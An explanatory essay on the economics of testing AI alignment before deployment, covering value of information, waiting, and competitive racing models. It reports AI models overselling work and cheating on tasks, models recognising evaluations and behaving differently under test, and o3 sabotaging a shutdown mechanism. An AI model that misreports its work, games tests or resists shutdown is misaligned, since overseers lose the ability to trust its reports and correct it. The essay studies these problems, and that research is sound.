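# Incentives to check AI alignment before deployment, and why developers may be too incautious

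## What checking alignment before release involves

Before releasing a model, an AI developer gathers evidence on what the model can do and how it tends to behave. The developer then chooses whether to release the model, test it further, retrain it, or hold it back until better tests exist. Testing takes money and time, and a rival may release first in the meantime. If the model behaves badly after release, much of the damage may fall on people who had no part in the choice. Economists and AI researchers have therefore asked whether developers, left to themselves, check less and wait less than would be good for everyone.

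### Alignment, verification and deployment

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare, similarly defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

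A system can fail without being misaligned. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a system built to make money on the stock market. If it misjudges a share price and loses money, the failure is one of competence, since it was still pursuing the objective its designer intended. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares the distinction between incompetence and misalignment to that between an employee who gives a bad presentation and one who steals from the company. He also distinguishes full alignment, which means no misaligned behaviour on any physically possible input, from practical alignment, which means none on the inputs the system will in fact receive. Practical alignment is what ultimately matters, but checking it requires a developer to make a judgement about inputs the system has not yet received.

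Misalignment can be mundane. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is one researcher's account of working mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It describes models that oversold their work, stopped early while claiming to have finished, and often cheated on very hard tasks without making that clear. The author suspects this comes from training that rewarded good-looking work on tasks where graders could not easily check quality, and does not attribute it to sabotage or a coherent hidden goal.

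Verification here means gathering evidence on whether a system is aligned. Engineers use the word more strictly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, defines it as a justification or guarantee that a system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"). Nobody can give strong guarantees of this kind for current AI models, so verification can raise or lower confidence that a model is aligned but cannot prove it.

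Deployment, or release, is the point at which a system leaves testing and can affect the world. It is often gradual. OpenAI first gave some people access to its model GPT-3, then opened a limited service that it still controlled. Deployment also doesn't have to involve customers. According to the Singapore Consensus, developers use their most capable models inside the company first, without external oversight, and by 2026 they were using them across the whole organisation, including to build new models and automate safety testing. If a developer finishes its checks just before customers get access, the model may already have had real influence for some time.

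### The kinds of check

The most common check is the behavioural evaluation, in which testers put the model in a set situation and score what it does. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether the model can find a software flaw. Others measure propensity, such as whether it cheats when given the chance. Alignment mostly concerns propensity. Evaluations are easy to repeat and let testers compare models, but good scores predict behaviour in real use less well than one would hope. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

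In red-teaming, testers try to make a particular model misbehave and change tactics as they learn, which a fixed test does not allow. The Singapore Consensus cites a competition whose entrants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. When a red team finds nothing, however, the developer learns much less than when it finds a problem, because the result depends on who the testers are, how many attempts they get and which tools the model can use. The model might also behave worse than anything the testers found.

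Interpretability researchers instead study the model's internals, looking for patterns that correspond to traits such as deception. In principle, this could expose a misaligned model even if its outward behaviour is faultless. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test. By adjusting its activations (the values the network computes as it processes text), they got it to behave during the test as it did with real users. But Hua's team had planted the fault themselves, and a developer facing an unknown fault has a harder job. Bengio and colleagues warn that interpretability methods rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead. The methods also require access to the model's internals, which an outside tester may not have.

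In a limited release, the developer gives the model to a restricted group and watches what happens. Some harms show up only in real use, because users do things that testers never think of. In a medical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. The developer also has more ways to limit the damage while few people have the model. But the first users carry the risk, and a failure that happens once in ten million uses probably won't happen in a small trial.

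Most of this evidence comes from the company that wants to sell the model. This is the main argument for outside review, in which an external evaluator tests the model or examines the developer's safety work. The Redwood Research post reports that the two Claude models were much more misaligned in use than their system cards (the documents in which a developer reports its tests) suggested. It attributes part of the gap to unusual usage and part to Anthropic fitting its work too closely to its own metrics and its own staff's experience. Commercial incentives or other biases might explain the rest. The post relies on one heavy user's impressions, which cannot establish how large the gap is, but outside reviewers are well placed to look for it. However, the Singapore Consensus calls AI auditing immature, and Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established way to validate, before release,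 a developer's own judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Why a bridge is easier to check

Regulators often require makers of safety-critical products to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but AI developers cannot yet show that a model meets one. Carlsmith attributes the difference partly to how well engineers understand what they build. Engineers design a bridge part by part from physical principles, so they can predict how it will behave in untested conditions. AI developers choose a network's size and training process, then have to experiment on the result to find out what they have made. Interpretability has advanced since Carlsmith wrote in 2021, but Bengio and colleagues still report that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output.

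A system that an optimising process has shaped to pass inspection may behave differently when no inspector is present, whereas a bridge carries the same load either way. Carlsmith retells a case in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms in an evolution simulation from replicating too fast. His program paused after each mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Without anything resembling a plan to deceive, the organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some of them passed the test.

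Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for measuring it, separates this ability from the inclination to act on it, since a model might recognise every test and behave no differently. If a model does act on it, testers may overestimate or underestimate its alignment. The model may behave well because it has recognised an alignment test, or badly because it has recognised a simulation in which its actions have no consequences. Testers cannot measure evaluation awareness just by counting how often a model mentions a test, because it may recognise one without saying so.

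A test can become much less informative if a misaligned model can recognise it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a model is aligned, and has a test that every aligned model passes and 80% of misaligned models fail. After a pass, the developer can be about 98% sure. Now suppose that a misaligned model recognises the test 90% of the time and always behaves well when it does. Its chance of passing rises from 20% to 92%, and a pass now raises the developer's confidence to only about 91%.

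*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) says that a model can appear safer partly because it recognises the test. Apollo Research, an external evaluator, decided for this reason that its tests of one Claude model could not offer reliable evidence of alignment. It is less clear how much awareness distorts results in general. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* calls it "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument", but also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that saying they are in a test has little effect on reasoning models' behaviour. Evidence of awareness is therefore a reason to trust a clean result less, but only weak evidence that the model is hiding anything.

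Carlsmith also considers how much damage mistakes could do. Aviation became safe after many crashes, each of which did limited damage. He compares a capable system that seeks power against its designers' wishes to an engineered virus escaping from a laboratory, because it might copy itself and become harder to stop as it spread. Developers of such a system would have little room for trial and error. The comparison does not fit a model that merely exaggerates the quality of its work. For that kind of model, the older approach of finding and fixing faults after release may work well enough.

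### The release decision

Why would anyone release a misaligned system? Carlsmith, whose concern is with systems that would seek power in unintended ways, divides the decision into what the decision-makers believe about the system's alignment and the costs and benefits that they count in each case. He sets this out as a diagram, but a formula does the same work. Let *p* be the probability they give to misalignment, *A* the net value they place on releasing an aligned system, and *M* the net value they place on releasing a misaligned one. The expected value of release is then

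(1 − *p*) × *A* + *p* × *M*

and they compare it with the value of the alternatives, such as more tests, retraining or scrapping the project. Carlsmith calls his version a toy model, and real executives need not do any such sum.

The accuracy of *p* depends on how much effort the developer puts into gathering evidence and how good its tools are. It also depends on how closely the tests resemble real use, on past experience with alignment problems, and on whether the system has deceived its testers. *A* includes profit, power, prestige and the good the system might do, along with the wish to keep up with a competitor or to stop someone else from deploying first. *M* includes lawsuits, regulation, lost reputation, harm to the decision-makers and their families, and concern for everyone else. But *M* need not be negative, because a developer may expect to profit for some time before anything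 goes wrong, or to contain the problem when it does.

A harmful release can therefore follow from a mistaken *p* or from an *M* that leaves out much of the harm. An honest mistake about *p* is not in itself a failure of incentives, but incentives can still affect *p*, because it depends on how thoroughly the developer checked and the developer pays for the checking.

### Why caution might be expected, and Grace's reply

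Developers have strong reasons of their own to be careful. Carlsmith observes that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, we would expect people to avoid flying, not to keep dying in crashes. A household robot that killed cats would not sell. Safety failures can also cost a company heavily. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly, with further losses from cancelled orders. The people who release a sufficiently dangerous AI system could also be among its victims, whereas someone who emits carbon bears little of the resulting harm.

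These incentives work best on faults that customers and managers can see. Carlsmith worries more about misaligned systems that do well enough in testing to be attractive than about systems that misbehave openly, which nobody would want to use. The Redwood Research author similarly sees about a 70% chance that the specific problems in the post would shrink greatly within a year, but doubts that commercial incentives alone will fix the versions that are harder to measure.

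AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written primarily by Katja Grace, raises a different objection, which applies even when the decision-maker knows about the danger. It concerns externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people other than the one who decides. Grace imagines someone who must either deploy the largest model to date or try to call off the project. This person believes that models will threaten humanity's existence at some scale, and that there is a 1% chance this model is large enough to do so. They care a lot about the future of humanity, but not ten times more than about their own career, so a 1% risk to humanity matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career. Calling off the project would be a bigger blow than that, so they deploy. Almost all of the harm from extinction would fall on other people, and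 someone who gave those losses full weight would judge the same 1% risk very differently.

The reasoning holds only if the danger is uncertain or distant enough not to outweigh the private gain. It is stronger if the person expects others to take the same risk anyway. Grace concludes that people in this position will take more risk than is best for society. The example shows that caring about humanity does not guarantee caution, but it cannot show how often real developers face such a choice or what they do. Carlsmith makes much the same point about externalities. But he notes that pharmaceutical companies also gain from being first, and their industry shows no race to the bottom on safety, possibly because market forces, regulation and legal liability maintain standards. Bengio and colleagues expect such pressures to work less well where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their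 source, as many harms from AI may be.

A developer is too incautious if it checks or waits less than it would if it counted everybody's costs and benefits. Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by releasing an aligned model and lose $400 million by releasing a misaligned one. If its only alternative is to release nothing, at a value of zero, the formula above favours release whenever the developer puts the chance of misalignment below 20%. Now suppose that a misaligned model would cost everyone together $4 billion, and that only the developer gains from an aligned one. Counting everybody, release is worthwhile only below about 2.4%, so a developer that releases at 10% is much too incautious. If an aligned model would instead bring everyone together $3 billion, through better medicines for example, the threshold rises to about 43%, and the same developer is too cautious if it holds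 the model back at 30%. These thresholds apply to what the developer could have known when it decided, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove that it was too incautious.

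## When waiting for better checks pays a single developer

A developer with no rival can take as long as it likes to check a model, but checking still costs money. Testing requires staff and computing power, and the delay postpones some sales and loses others. Some tests also fail aligned models, so the developer retrains or shelves a product it could safely have sold. In return, a test may stop the developer from releasing a misaligned model. An example with invented figures shows how much that is worth, and to whom.

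### What a test is worth

Suppose a developer would make a profit of 10 by releasing an aligned model and lose 100 by releasing a misaligned one, and puts the chance of misalignment at 5%. If it releases without testing, its expected value is

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

Now give it a test that every aligned model passes and 60% of misaligned models fail. If the developer scraps any model that fails, the expected value becomes

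0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 7.5

The test is therefore worth up to 3. Economists call this the value of information, which is how much better someone expects to do by deciding after seeing the evidence instead of before. Even a perfect test would be worth only 5 to this developer.

Information has value only if it might change the decision. If the test also failed 10% of aligned models, it would be worth about 2. If it failed 32% of them, it would be worth nothing, because failing it would be such weak evidence of misalignment that the developer might as well release anyway.

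The test's value also depends on how likely the developer thinks misalignment is. If it put the chance at 1%, the original test would be worth only 0.6. The test is worth most, about 5.5, to a developer that puts the chance at 9%, because that developer is undecided about releasing. So an overconfident developer will test too little even if it would bear every loss itself.

Suppose next that a misaligned model would cost everyone together 2,000, and that the developer's profit is the only benefit of an aligned one. Releasing after the 60% test then has an expected value of −30.5, and release is justified only if the test catches at least about 90.5% of misaligned models. The developer counts only its own loss of 100, so it would release with the 60% test or with no test. If it would release anyway, the 60% test spares everyone together an expected loss of 60, but the developer would pay at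 most 3 for it.

Benefits to other people can reverse this conclusion. If an aligned model's total benefit to everyone were 100 instead of 10, a test that caught just 5% of misaligned models would be enough to justify release.

### The option value of waiting

A developer that has the 60% test today may also expect a later test that catches 95% of misaligned models. Release after the better test is worth 9.25 to the developer, against 7.5 today, so it gains by waiting unless the delay reduces the value by more than about 19%. It can wait almost 21 months before the delay outweighs the gain if the value shrinks by 1% a month, but only about four months if it shrinks by 5% a month.

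The option value of waiting is what the developer gains by postponing the decision until it knows more. Waiting has this value because a developer that holds a model back can still release it later, but one that releases it may be unable to undo the damage. Waiting can be worthwhile even if the better test isn't certain to arrive. If a year's wait reduces the value by 10%, and the developer can still use the 60% test if the better one doesn't arrive, waiting is worthwhile as long as the better test has at least a 48% chance of arriving within the year.

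Everyone else has more reason to want the developer to wait. Using the figures above and counting only profit as a benefit, releasing after the 95% test has positive value for society as a whole, while releasing today has negative value. So waiting is better for society even if the delay destroys most of the value, because the best alternative is not to release at all. But a developer that would lose a quarter of the value by waiting will release today.

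Waiting has no option value if the checks do not improve, because the developer loses sales and learns nothing. It has very little if the harm is reversible. Suppose the developer could withdraw a misaligned model quickly and lose 5 instead of 100. The better test would then add less than 0.1 to the value of release, which wouldn't justify even a 1% loss from delay. Waiting also achieves nothing if a fault shows up only in use, because an unreleased model produces no evidence of it.

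### Learning from time and learning from use

Economists who have studied the speed of AI adoption reach different answers largely because they make different assumptions about how much evidence comes from waiting and how much comes from use.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that evidence comes with time alone. They study a whole economy and consider a broader danger than misalignment, that a technology turns out to have many harmful uses. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. After a disaster, some of the sectors that have switched cannot go back. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the new technology in a disaster, so the least dangerous sectors should switch first.

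In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology are stuck with it. By their formula, that 20% chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption here because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and because the output lost to a short delay is smaller relative to all the output still to come. When the possible damage is small, faster growth speeds up adoption.

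Firms in this economy follow the same rule but count only the damage they would bear themselves, so they switch too early. They may also switch in the wrong order if the sectors where society would suffer most are ones where firms would suffer little. This is the same externality as in the numerical example, spread over time. The figure of 40 to 60 years is much less secure because it assumes that evidence arrives very slowly, and at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology.

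Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces that last assumption. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first is proportional to how widely people use the technology. He compares the best rate of early adoption with the best rate if nobody could learn about harms. An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology on present evidence, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

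| Source of evidence | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Faster | Slower for an optimist; can be faster for a pessimist |
| Laboratory tests | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

Suppose there is no test, the earlier example's profit of 10 or loss of 100 arises in each of two periods, and the second period counts nine-tenths as much as the first. A developer that could learn nothing from use would release only if the chance of misalignment were below about 9%. If a full release is certain to reveal misalignment by the end of the first period, and the developer can then withdraw the model, it gains by releasing at any chance up to about 16%. Between 9% and 16%, it accepts an expected loss in the first period to learn whether to keep the model in use for the second.

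If the developer cannot withdraw the model from people who already have it, a partial release may still make sense. If the model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, the best choice in Gans's set-up is to release it to about 44% of users first, and to the rest if nothing goes wrong. An even smaller trial may be enough, as in the beta tests that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles modelled.

A small trial helps only if the damage it does is in proportion to its size, which would not be true if a single copy could do irreparable harm. It would also reveal little if the model behaved well until it had more users or more access.

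Gans's case is strongest for harms that depend on how people react. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. None of these is an alignment problem. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work when the same process operates in the laboratory and in the world, as with drugs. Alignment falls between these cases, because developers can find much misbehaviour before release, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

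*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale back down. Even if scaling up may look worthwhile today, counting what the firm would learn from it, the firm may do better to hold back, because bad news could arrive later and the firm could then stop at a lower level. If the technology turns out to be good, however, the firm gives up some gain by holding back.

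Koh and Sanguanmoo then ask how a regulator should handle a firm that gives less weight to harm than society does, or gains more from success, and that may also know more than the regulator. They prove that the policy with the best worst-case outcome is a cap on scale that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The regulator needs no rule against going too slowly, since when such a firm stays below the cap because it might learn something bad, society has at least as much reason to want that caution. The proof does not establish where the cap should be, and setting it is most of the difficulty in practice.

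They add that waiting can give a developer time to make repairs as well as gather evidence. This matters for alignment because a developer that finds a fault can retrain the model. In the numerical example, the developer scraps a model that fails, so the example understates the value of finding faults early.

People disagree in the same way about the open letter of March 2023, which asked AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Acemoglu signed it, according to a guest feature in Business and Finance. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the call now looks premature, because by the time they wrote, more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. That is some evidence for learning by use, but a pause may still have been sensible given what people knew in 2023, because risks worth avoiding often do not materialize.

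### When a pause does most good

In the numerical example, a model that the developer holds back does no harm. But a developer may keep using the model inside the company, where it could still do harm. Li Gan (not the Joshua Gans discussed above) includes this danger in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). He studies pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He follows a developer from the point where AI fully automates software engineering to the point where it outperforms top experts at virtually everything. The catastrophe he considers is an irreversible loss of human control.

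Part of the risk comes from operating the current model, and builds up month by month. The rest comes from each step to a stronger model. A pause stops the steps, but the current model stays in operation. If the developer afterwards continues exactly as it would have done, a short pause reduces the total risk, per month of pause, by about

*m* × *A* − *w*

where *m* is the fraction of later risk that a month of safety research removes, *A* is the risk still ahead and *w* is the monthly risk from the current model. Gan measures risk as a monthly hazard rate added up over time, on which scale a 75% chance of catastrophe is 1.386. In his main scenario, a month's pause at the start is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The value falls as development goes on, because the current model becomes more dangerous and less of the path remains to protect. It turns negative at about month 16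 of 18, after which a pause adds risk.

A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe in this scenario from 75% to 15%. A later pause can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings go out of date. When Gan assumes that the productivity of safety research triples over the period and that half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to start the pause is about month 9. Pausing then leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing immediately. In these cases, pausing too early therefore does little harm compared with waiting too long, which may remove the benefit of pausing entirely.

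Slowing down can be harmful if safety research achieves nothing. One rule Gan considers limits the share of computing power used for capability research, so the developer spends longer with each dangerous model. When safety research is useless, this limit raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. An early pause still lowers it by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the developer later moves through the dangerous stages faster. The pause would help less, or even do harm, if faster steps were disproportionately risky.

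Customers also lose from the delay. Gan looks for the cheapest plan that begins with a period of pure safety research, keeps the monthly risk below a set ceiling, and delays development by no more than a year. In the main scenario, customers lose about 4% of the value of five years of AI services under this plan, but about half of the value of the first two years.

Gan took the 75% and several other inputs from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%, and that nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes. His percentages are therefore illustrations, and the formula is more useful. In it, the case for a pause depends on how productive safety research is, how much risk lies ahead and how dangerous the current model already is.

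### Whether checks can keep up

Waiting for better checks makes sense only if they improve quickly enough. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating work will fall faster than the cost of checking it. In their theory, the cost of having AI do a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of having a person check the result is

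wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ the checker's experience

Computing power does not appear in this second formula. Doubling it halves the cost of automation but leaves the cost of human checking unchanged. More tasks are then cheap to automate but too expensive to check, which gives firms a reason to use AI for them unchecked. Whether a check is too expensive depends on who pays for it. In the numerical example, the developer would pay at most 3 for a test that was worth 60 to everyone.

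Catalini and colleagues also expect checkers to become scarcer, because people gain expertise by doing the routine work that AI takes over. In the simplest version of their theory, halving the time people spend on such work and on deliberate practice eventually halves their experience and doubles the cost of checking. They cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Fewer trainees today could well mean fewer experts later, but the study did not measure anyone's ability to check AI. The theory is also inconsistent on this point. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues let experts' pay rise faster than their experience, which implies that a loss of experience makes checking cheaper.

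The widening gap follows from the assumptions in the two formulas, so the argument is only as good as those assumptions. The most doubtful one concerns AI systems that check other AI systems. Catalini and colleagues accept that this kind of checking also gets cheaper as computing power grows, but they assume that it makes alignment decay much faster, because a checker that resembles the system it checks will share its blind spots. The concern is reasonable, but they assume the size of the penalty without estimating it.

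How much a second test adds depends on how often it misses the same models as the first. If two tests each catch 60% of misaligned models and their errors are independent, together they catch 84%. If they miss exactly the same models, the second test adds nothing. Experiments are needed to find out where real AI checkers fall between these extremes.

The theory also allows for tasks that are easy to check. Catalini and colleagues give the examples of mathematical proofs and protein structures, which people can confirm without understanding how the AI reached them. Alignment can't be confirmed this way at present, since it includes how a model behaves when nobody is watching. In their terms, the time until the outcome is known may be very long.

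However, their formula is based on the cost of checking each task, whereas a developer that tests a model before release can spread the cost over every copy it sells. This should make testing before release much cheaper than checking each task, though a more capable model also has more kinds of behaviour to test.

Catalini and colleagues cite experiments as evidence that the danger is real. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. These experiments show that a model can pursue a task in ways its users do not want. They do not measure whether the cost of finding such faults is falling more slowly than the cost of automation, and testers did find this fault.

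Even if Catalini and colleagues are right that checks are falling further behind the newest systems, a developer can keep one model unchanged and undeployed while the checks catch up with it. But the model loses value as the developer's own next model approaches, so faster progress shortens the time for which waiting is worthwhile.

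## How competition changes the decision to release

A developer loses more by waiting when it has a rival. Customers who would have bought its model next year may by then have chosen the rival's, and they may not switch. Economists call the lasting gain from releasing before rivals a first-mover advantage. If this advantage is large enough, two developers may both release after a weak test, even though each would do better if both waited for a stronger one.

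### Two developers and a better test

In the earlier example, an aligned model earns its developer 10, a misaligned one costs it 100, and the chance of misalignment is 5%. Today's test catches 60% of misaligned models, and a test that catches 95% will be available later. Now the developer has a rival in the same position. The two compete for a single profit of 10, which they split equally if they release at the same time. Otherwise, the first to release takes 70%. Waiting has no other cost. Each developer loses 100 if its own model is misaligned, and nothing if its rival's is.

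If both wait for the better test, each can expect

0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

and if both release today, each can expect

0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 2.75

A developer that releases alone gets 4.65, because its share of the profit rises from 5 to 7. The one that waits gets 2.6.

| Payoff to the developer | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Developer releases | 4.65 | 2.75 |

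Whatever the rival does, the developer gets 0.15 more by releasing than by waiting. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both release and get 2.75 each, when they would have got 4.5 each if both had waited. This is a race to the bottom, in which rivals each release earlier than they would if they could decide together. A developer without a rival would have waited for the better test even if the delay had reduced the value by 18%, but here neither waits even though the delay doesn't reduce the value at all.

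Competition starts a race only when the head start is worth more to a developer than the better test. The better test is worth 1.75 to each developer, because it cuts the expected loss from 2 to 0.25. Going first is worth 1.9 if the leader takes 70% of the market, but only about 1.4 if it takes 65%. At 65%, waiting is the better choice for both developers, whatever the other does. Going first becomes the better choice once the leader's share passes about 68%. That threshold would rise to about 87% if the loss from a misaligned model were 200 instead of 100, because the better test would be worth twice as much.

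Racing leaves the two developers a combined 3.5 worse off, and it may harm other people far more. If a misaligned model would do 2,000 of damage to everyone in total, as before, releasing after the weaker test raises the two models' combined expected damage from 10 to 80.

### How much going first is worth

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons why the first developer to release might keep its lead. Users' prompts and corrections help a developer improve its model, and a better model attracts more users. A developer can also use a strong model to build the next one. Customers whose AI agent has learned their habits lose something by switching. These reasons don't establish whether the leader's share is nearer 55% or 70%. The paper also cites Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the advantage from user data may be weak when rivals can get similar data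 or when extra data soon stops helping.

Their own model has two firms and two periods. A firm can release its AI system in the first period, which shows for certain whether the system is safe, or it can run a test in that period and decide in the second. If a released system turns out to be unsafe, the firm can withdraw it and stop the harm. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half of the market if the other joins later. Profits and losses are proportional to market share. The two firms' systems may have correlated flaws, because developers build similar systems in similar ways.

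Suppose a safe model earns 10, an unsafe one loses 100, each model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and a test catches every unsafe model. Suppose also that the two periods count equally and the correlation between the flaws is one half. Releasing at once then loses 1 on average in the first period, and the firms learn nothing from it that they wouldn't learn from the test, so their combined profit would be highest if they waited. By Choi and colleagues' formulas, each firm will still release at once if the leader keeps more than about 62% of the market. Both will wait if the leader keeps less than about 56%.

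Between 56% and 62%, each firm releases early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to the fear of missing out. It arises because firms that release together share the market, and therefore the early losses, so a firm loses less by joining a race than by starting one. Both firms would be better off if both waited, but neither can be sure that the other will.

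Correlated flaws make a race more likely here. If one firm's model is safe, the other's tends to be safe too, so the firm is more likely to face a competitor later and a head start is more valuable. With these figures the effect is slight, moving the tipping point from about 62.3% if the flaws are independent to 61.1% if they are identical.

Competition can also make firms too slow. When two models are so alike that either both are safe or neither is, each firm can learn whether its own model is safe by watching the other's release. Suppose the profit is still 10 and the loss 100, but the chance of a flaw rises to 13%, the test catches 80% of unsafe models, and the first firm to release gets 60% of the market. The firms would make a combined 4.4 if either or both released immediately, and 4.0 if both tested first. But a firm that released first alone would make only 0.9, while the other would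 make 3.5. Since each makes 2.0 if both test, neither wants to go first.

"Too slow" here means too slow to maximize the firms' joint profit. Choi and colleagues show that if an unsafe model would greatly harm the public, society usually does best when neither firm releases early, so the firms' reluctance is then welcome. Free-riding also works only if the flaw shows up soon after release, and misalignment may not.

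Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper, considers whether a regulator could end the race by requiring a waiting period during which developers may not change their models. Firms respond by declaring their models finished sooner. If the waiting period is short, they release less developed models at the same time as before. But Qi assumes that nobody learns anything during the wait, which removes the usual reason for requiring one. In Qi's analysis, a minimum quality standard works well if the regulator can set it correctly.

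### When a disaster would ruin every developer

So far each developer has been harmed only by its own faults. A loss of control over a very capable system might ruin every developer, along with everyone else. Whether this shared danger makes them all careful depends on whether one developer's restraint would make the disaster less likely.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two players who could each deploy artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work that people do. Suppose an AGI has an 80% chance of being aligned, is worth 10 if it is, and costs 1 to deploy, and that a disaster would cost each player 100. The player who deploys first can expect

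0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 − 1 = −13

and the other, who gets no share of the prize but suffers the same disaster, can expect −20. Deploying is a terrible bet, but it is better by 7 than letting the rival make the same bet. If the disaster would cost 1,000, the figures become −193 and −200, and the difference is still 7. The size of the disaster has cancelled out. Tan calls the range of cases in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region".

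Fear of disaster can even make a player release sooner. If a player believes its own system has an 85% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 80%, it has an additional reason to go first. That reason is worth 5 when the loss from disaster is 100, and 50 when the loss is 1,000. The players most worried about catastrophe might therefore be in the greatest hurry, as long as each thinks its own system is more likely to be aligned.

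This assumes that if one player holds back, the other deploys immediately. If holding back meant that nobody deployed for another year, the cost of the disaster would no longer cancel out, because waiting would postpone the danger and perhaps reduce it. Tan cites work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who find that when both players are still free to hold back, mutual restraint is stable if the cost of misalignment exceeds the first-mover advantage.

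### When firms would pace each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, also assume a disaster that ruins everyone, but in their model restraint can reduce the risk. They ask when two profit-maximising firms would pace AI development without a government requiring it. Public calls for pacing had raised this question earlier in 2026.

Each firm develops at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), which it can change at any time, and each can see how far the other has got. A safety threshold marks the level of capability that safety research and institutions are ready for. It rises at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable of the two firms is at or below the threshold. Once that firm goes above it, both firms face a hazard, a chance per year of a disaster that would end their profits for good. In the general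 model, the hazard can grow as the leading firm gets further above the threshold. In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant, λ.

A firm's profit grows at the rate α when it develops at full speed, and shrinks at the rate β when its rival does. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if both develop at full speed. The firms discount future profits at the rate *r*.

Start with two equally capable firms exactly at the threshold. If both develop at speed *g*, they stay there and run no risk, and their profits grow at *g*(α − β). The value of all their future profits, as a multiple of this year's, is

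1 ÷ [*r* − *g*(α − β)]

If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard works like an additional discount:

1 ÷ [*r* + λ − (α − β)]

Comparing the two, joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by slowing from full speed to *g*. Pacing together is worthwhile for them when the hazard they avoid is at least that large.

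If its rival will race no matter what, a firm in the lead can still remove the danger by slowing to *g*, but only until the rival catches up. Because the rival doesn't slow in return, the firm gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α, which is more than before. It slows down only if λ is greater than (1 − *g*)α.

As an invented example, suppose that a firm moving at full speed raises its own profit by 40% a year and lowers its rival's by 20% a year. Suppose also that safety advances at half the maximum speed of capability, and that the firms discount the future at 30% a year. The two cutoffs are then hazards of 10% and 20% a year.

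| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 5 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 15% a year | 5 | 4 | Racing or pacing |
| 25% a year | 5 | 2.9 | Pacing |

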